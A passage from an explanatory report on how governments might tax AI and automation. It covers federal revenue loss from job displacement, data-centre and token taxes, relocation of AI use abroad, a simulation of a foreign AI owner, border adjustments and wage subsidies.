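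Wenger (2026), in the RAND paper *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, reports that taxes on labour provide about two thirds of US federal revenue and that AI could displace 10 to 15 percent of Americans' working hours over the next 15 years. If pay fell in proportion and nobody found other work, federal revenue would fall by roughly 7 to 10 percent. The loss could be larger because Wenger expects AI to hit highly paid workers hardest, such as lawyers and software developers, who pay higher tax rates.

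The outcome depends on whether displaced people find new jobs and on what AI suppliers charge. Price and Suresh (2026), in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, the longer RAND study, combine these two factors into four scenarios. If AI companies can charge monopoly prices, most of the lost wages become profits, and corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labour. If competition pushes the price of AI down to its cost, there is little profit to tax, and falling prices reduce other tax receipts. Even if displaced workers found similar pay elsewhere, the government would lose as much revenue as in a recession.

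Profits can be taxed as heavily as wages once taxes on shareholders are included. A company pays 21 percent tax on its profits. If it distributes the rest and shareholders pay the top investment rate of 23.8 percent, the combined tax on $100,000 of profit is about $39,800, compared with $37,000 of income tax on the same amount of salary at the top rate of 37 percent. Axios compares the 37 and 21 percent rates without counting the tax on shareholders. The government loses revenue mainly when companies keep their profits or when the shares belong to retirement accounts and charitable endowments.

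Faster growth could also offset any revenue lost as income shifts from wages to profits. Iselin and Nunn (2026), in *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, project that rapid AI growth could raise federal revenue by up to $216 billion by 2030, with little change in their slow-growth scenario. The technology think tank ITIF (2026) argues that the tax base would shrink only if labour's share of income fell dramatically for many years, which it considers highly unlikely because it expects most displaced workers to find new jobs. The Tax Foundation accepts that governments should act but wants reforms that would make sense however AI develops.

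RAND's researchers suggest taxes that do not depend on wages, including higher corporate and excise taxes, along with measures that raise the demand for labour. None of these measures requires counting replaced workers. A token tax that charges both support companies equally is also less of a problem when the goal is to raise money, though taxing a business input still discourages useful work.

A token tax would not reliably replace payroll revenue if AI became very cheap. At 10 percent, it would collect $40,000 a year from the company that dismissed 40 people, about a quarter of the contributions the company no longer pays. If the same tokens later cost a tenth as much, the tax would bring in $4,000.

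## Relocation, imported AI and taxes that stop at the border

A tax on automation in one country does not apply to companies elsewhere. Suppose the government charges the support company from the previous section $15,000 for each job it replaces. The company replaces 40 of its 100 staff with $400,000 worth of AI, and its yearly costs, including the tax, fall from $5 million to $4 million. A competitor in a country without the tax does the same, and its costs fall to $3.4 million.

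The company could move its support work to that country. If the government taxes domestic AI suppliers instead of employers, the company could stay and buy AI from a foreign supplier. Or it could stay, pay the tax and lose customers to the competitor, which can charge 6 percent less. If the competitor takes all of the company's business, 100 people lose their jobs instead of 40.

Firms have fewer ways to avoid a tax on physical robots than a tax on software. A robot that cleans hotel rooms has to be in the hotel, so taxing it does not move the work abroad. A car factory can relocate with its robots, or lose sales to a more automated foreign factory, but it cannot rent a robot in another country to weld cars at home. Software running abroad can answer a domestic customer's email without anything passing through customs.

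| What the government taxes | Can the taxed activity move abroad? | Does buying foreign AI or robots avoid the tax? | Do foreign competitors of local employers gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres in the country | Yes | Yes | Little, because employers can avoid the tax |
| AI companies in the country | Yes | Yes | Little, for the same reason |
| Robots working in the country | Factories can move, hotels cannot | No | Yes, if the product crosses borders |
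| AI that local employers use | Yes, if they move the work | No, if the tax office can see the purchase | Yes, if the product or service crosses borders |

Several American proposals would tax data centres. Thomson Reuters' *Experts Unpack Proliferating AI Tax Proposals* describes a bill from Representative Andrea Salinas that would charge data centres with more than one megawatt of capacity 1 cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity. A 100-megawatt centre would pay at most $8.8 million a year, which is little compared with the billions of dollars that the centre and its chips cost. A much higher charge could send the computing elsewhere, as Faivre and Cen warn in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*.

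The Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) would tax the receipts of data centres in the United States at a low single-digit percentage. The staff have not decided how to treat foreign centres that serve American customers, but they note that America's lead in data centres and obstacles other than tax may keep companies from using foreign ones. If a data centre in space were claimed to be non-American, its American customers would have to withhold tax from their payments.

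### Why each country would choose a lower tax

The corrective tax charges a firm for the sales its rivals lose, but a national government has little reason to count the losses of foreign rivals. In the seven-firm example, each automated task removes 0.35 of spending, and the tax is 0.30. If a share m of that spending would have gone on imports, the tax that corrects the national loss is

τ = (1 − m)ℓ(1 − 1/N)

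If m is one third, domestic firms lose 0.233 per task and the tax falls to 0.20. The reduction would be smaller in the United States, where imports equal about a seventh of GDP.

Suppose many identical countries each have seven such firms. A government acting alone sets the tax at 0.20, and its firms automate 0.47 of their work. Governments deciding together would count the whole loss of 0.35, set the tax at about 0.32 and bring automation down to 0.35. That tax is slightly above the original 0.30 because each firm now bears less of the loss itself. If half of each country's imports came from countries in the same tax agreement, those countries would set the tax at 0.26. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, an agreement among only some firms falls short for the same reason, since its members ignore what everyone else loses.

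Even so, separate national taxes would remove 86 percent of owners' loss without a tax, as long as no firm moved. Relocation is the greater danger. With a tax of 0.20, people still do 53 percent of each firm's work, compared with 33 percent without it. But a firm that leaves takes all of its work with it, so if three of the seven left, people in the country would have less work than with no tax.

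Each firm would gain 0.113 a year by leaving, or 11 percent of its original wage bill. The government could reduce that gain to 0.02 by sharing the revenue equally among the firms that stay, but it would then have none left for displaced workers.

Importing AI strengthens the case for a tax. If the AI supplier is in the same country and its staff and owners spend a fifth of its income on the seven firms' products, then 0.06 of the 0.30 that a firm pays for each automated task returns to the seven firms as spending, and the corrective tax falls from 0.30 to 0.25. If the supplier is abroad, that spending does not return and the tax stays at 0.30. A country that buys AI therefore has reason to tax its use more heavily than the country that sells it does.

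These rates all treat lost sales as the harm. If the government instead based the tax on the output that displaced workers stop producing, imports would not lower the rate, because that output is lost at home whether the workers used to buy domestic or imported goods.

### A simulation with a foreign AI owner

In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Leonard Wossnig of University College London asks which taxes can reach the profits from AI that Britain buys from an American or Chinese company. In his simulation, robots work alongside routine workers and AI works alongside office workers. The AI's owner charges a licence fee worth about 13 percent of national output. British companies deduct the fee as an expense, so corporation tax collects almost nothing from it. The table shows the results once the economy has settled.

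| Tax | Revenue, as a share of output | Share of the country's capital that foreigners own |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 69% |
| 15% on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% of licence fees, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |
| Robot tax and AI levy, with AI servers in the country | 5.2% | 48% |

The robot tax does not leak across the border, because robots work where their owners install them. It raises little revenue because competition has reduced the return on robots to a normal level, while the AI owner keeps earning its fee.

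The last column depends on the assumption that the foreign owner spends all its fees on British assets. When Wossnig instead lets the owner take the fees out of Britain as goods, foreign ownership can fall to zero, but national output is about 30 percent lower because less of the money is invested in Britain.

He also assumes the size of the fee. The leading AI companies were losing money when he wrote, so the large, lasting profits in the simulation were a guess about the future. Output in the simulation is always as high as the economy's capacity allows, so it cannot show whether displaced workers' lost spending does any harm.

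His favoured taxes are also meant to raise revenue rather than slow automation. An AI supplier that already charges as much as its customers will pay has little reason to raise its price when a government taxes its profit. Employers then pay the same for AI and replace just as many workers.

### Palmer Luckey's objection

Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, called Mark Cuban's token tax "just a tax on American companies" that would make foreign models more attractive. The AI Daily Brief reported both this and Friedman's similar argument that American businesses would send their work to foreign suppliers.

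Wossnig thinks Luckey's objection is right for the United States, where most of the suppliers are, but not for a country that imports AI. In his simulation, the levy still raises 3.7 percent of output when he moves 80 percent of the AI servers out of the country. He acknowledges that this follows from how he defines the levy, which applies to AI revenue earned in the country wherever the servers are. Customers in the simulation also cannot switch to an untaxed supplier, so it does not test his view that Luckey is right about the United States.

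The owner can better avoid the tax by recording the licence fee in a low-tax country. When the simulated owner can do this easily, revenue from the combined taxes falls from 7.6 to 5.3 percent of output. The owner may also supply less AI if the tax lowers its earnings. In one version of the simulation, output falls to 78 percent of its untaxed level, although revenue keeps rising as the levy goes from zero to 40 percent. That version limits how much damage the tax can do in each period, so it does not prove that a high levy would always raise more money.

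A country could also encourage the use of free, downloadable AI models, and competition from them would eliminate the licence fee. Foreign owners would then buy less of the country's capital, but the government would have no fee to tax. If competition made AI cheaper, employers would also automate more, whereas a corrective tax is meant to make them automate less.

### What other taxes have done

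Wossnig bases the owner's response on a review by Heckemeyer and Overesch (2017), *Multinationals' Profit Response to Tax Differentials*. They found that multinationals report about 0.8 percent less profit in a country for each percentage point its tax rate rises relative to other countries' rates. A ten-point difference would therefore move about 8 percent of reported profit. Most of the shifting happens through licence fees and the prices subsidiaries charge one another, and an AI company could move its income the same way.

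Taxes also affect where companies put factories and offices. In *Taxation and Foreign Direct Investment* (2003), de Mooij and Ederveen report a typical estimate of 3.3 percent less foreign investment for each extra percentage point of tax. That figure covers only investment by foreign companies, which can choose other countries, so total investment should fall by less. The corrective tax in the main example would double the price of AI, a far larger change than these studies cover.

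Taxes on digital services are a closer comparison. Since 2020, Britain has taxed large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces at 2 percent of their revenue from British users. The National Audit Office reported that the tax raised £358 million in its first year, about 30 percent more than forecast. The companies could not avoid it by moving servers, so Amazon raised its fees for British sellers by 2 percent, and Google added 2 percent to advertisers' bills. A corrective tax on AI would likewise need to reach employers through higher prices.

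Digital taxes have led to trade disputes. The United States investigated those of countries including France, Italy and Britain, announced 25 percent tariffs and then suspended them. According to Wossnig, Canada and India later dropped their taxes and Italy agreed to reform its own. He expects a country that taxes imported AI to face the same pressure. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries act together, as the European Union did when it adopted its data protection and AI laws despite American opposition.

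### Carbon leakage and border adjustment

Economists have studied relocation most closely for carbon prices. If a European steelworks cuts its emissions by 100 tonnes and foreign steelworks emit 14 tonnes more as a result, the leakage rate is 14 percent. That was the average across the economic models that Branger and Quirion (2014) reviewed in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments Prevent Carbon Leakage and Heavy Industry Competitiveness Losses?* When the models included a charge on the carbon in imports, the average fell to 6 percent.

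Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, looked at actual trade and found no evidence of leakage. But carbon prices were low in the years they studied, and the EU gave many factories free permits. Their finding is only mildly reassuring for an automation tax, because a company can move software work abroad in weeks, whereas steel is heavy and steelworks are expensive to move.

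Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that an automation tax in one country could push the use of AI abroad, so they suggest a border adjustment similar to the EU's carbon charge on imports. The EU charge began to apply in January 2026 to goods such as steel, cement, aluminium and fertiliser. Importers do not start buying the certificates to cover it until February 2027, so nobody can yet measure how well it works.

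An automation charge at the border would be much harder to calculate than a carbon charge. An inspector can estimate the carbon released in making a tonne of steel, but would struggle to work out how many people a foreign insurer once employed to handle a claim. Carbon emissions also warm every country, wherever they are released, whereas most of the spending lost when a foreign company replaces its staff would have gone to firms in its own country. A border charge could protect domestic companies from untaxed competitors, but it would mostly charge for harm done elsewhere.

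Exports create a further problem, because the government would have to refund the automation tax on them to keep domestic companies competitive abroad. A call centre that serves foreign customers could then replace all its staff without paying the tax, even though those workers live in the country and used to spend their wages there.

### Charging for AI where the customer is

A country can avoid much of this problem by taxing AI where employers use it. Irwin and colleagues' token tax is already based on the customer's location, but it exempts businesses, which a corrective tax could not do.

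Many countries already collect value-added tax on foreign digital services in this way. A foreign supplier selling to private customers registers with the tax office and adds the tax to their bills, while a business customer usually reports the purchase and accounts for the tax itself. Under a 10 percent AI tax, the support company would owe $40,000 on its $400,000 of tokens whether the servers were in London or Oregon, so it could not avoid the tax by switching to a foreign supplier.

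The method depends on an invoice for AI, and a company running a free model on its own machines doesn't receive one. According to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, his bill would make a company that deploys such a model pay the tax itself if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. That would cover these companies in principle, but the tax office would again have to find out why a company employs fewer people.

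A company can also buy finished work instead of AI. If the support company hires a foreign firm to answer its customers, the invoice is for customer support and does not show the foreign firm's AI use. A multinational could have a foreign subsidiary buy the AI and charge the rest of the group a management fee. To catch these cases, a government would have to tax imported services according to how much AI went into them, which raises the same difficulties as a border adjustment.

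### How far a wage subsidy avoids the border

A wage subsidy pays an employer for the jobs it keeps in the country, so the government does not need to know where the employer's AI comes from. The table shows the support company's yearly staff and AI costs, including any tax or subsidy.

| Policy | Keeps all 100 staff | Replaces 40 with AI |
|---|---|---|
| None, as in the competitor's country | $5.0 million | $3.4 million |
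| Tax of $15,000 for each job replaced | $5.0 million | $4.0 million |
| Subsidy of $15,000 for each job kept | $3.5 million | $2.5 million |

Under either policy, replacing 40 people saves the company $1 million instead of $1.6 million. But an automated company has higher costs than its foreign competitor under the tax and lower costs under the subsidy. With the subsidy, the company also can't avoid the $15,000 loss for each job it cuts by moving the work abroad or hiring a foreign firm that uses AI.

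Openness to trade still lowers the right payment per job. If displaced workers would have spent a third of the money on imports, a government that counts only domestic losses would pay $10,000 per job instead of $15,000.

The government also has to fund the subsidy, and it can lose tax revenue when firms move profits abroad. In the closed seven-firm example, a profit tax of about 16.5 percent covers the cost. If all seven firms were multinationals that moved profits as readily as those in Heckemeyer and Overesch's review, the rate would have to be nearly 20 percent. Taxes on land or consumer spending would lose much less revenue abroad, but a consumption tax would reduce some of the spending that the subsidy was meant to preserve.

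Other countries may also object, since the subsidy helps domestic companies take customers from theirs. World Trade Organization rules allow countries to act mainly against subsidies for particular companies or industries. A subsidy for call centres alone would therefore be easier to challenge than one for every employer, though it would cost less.
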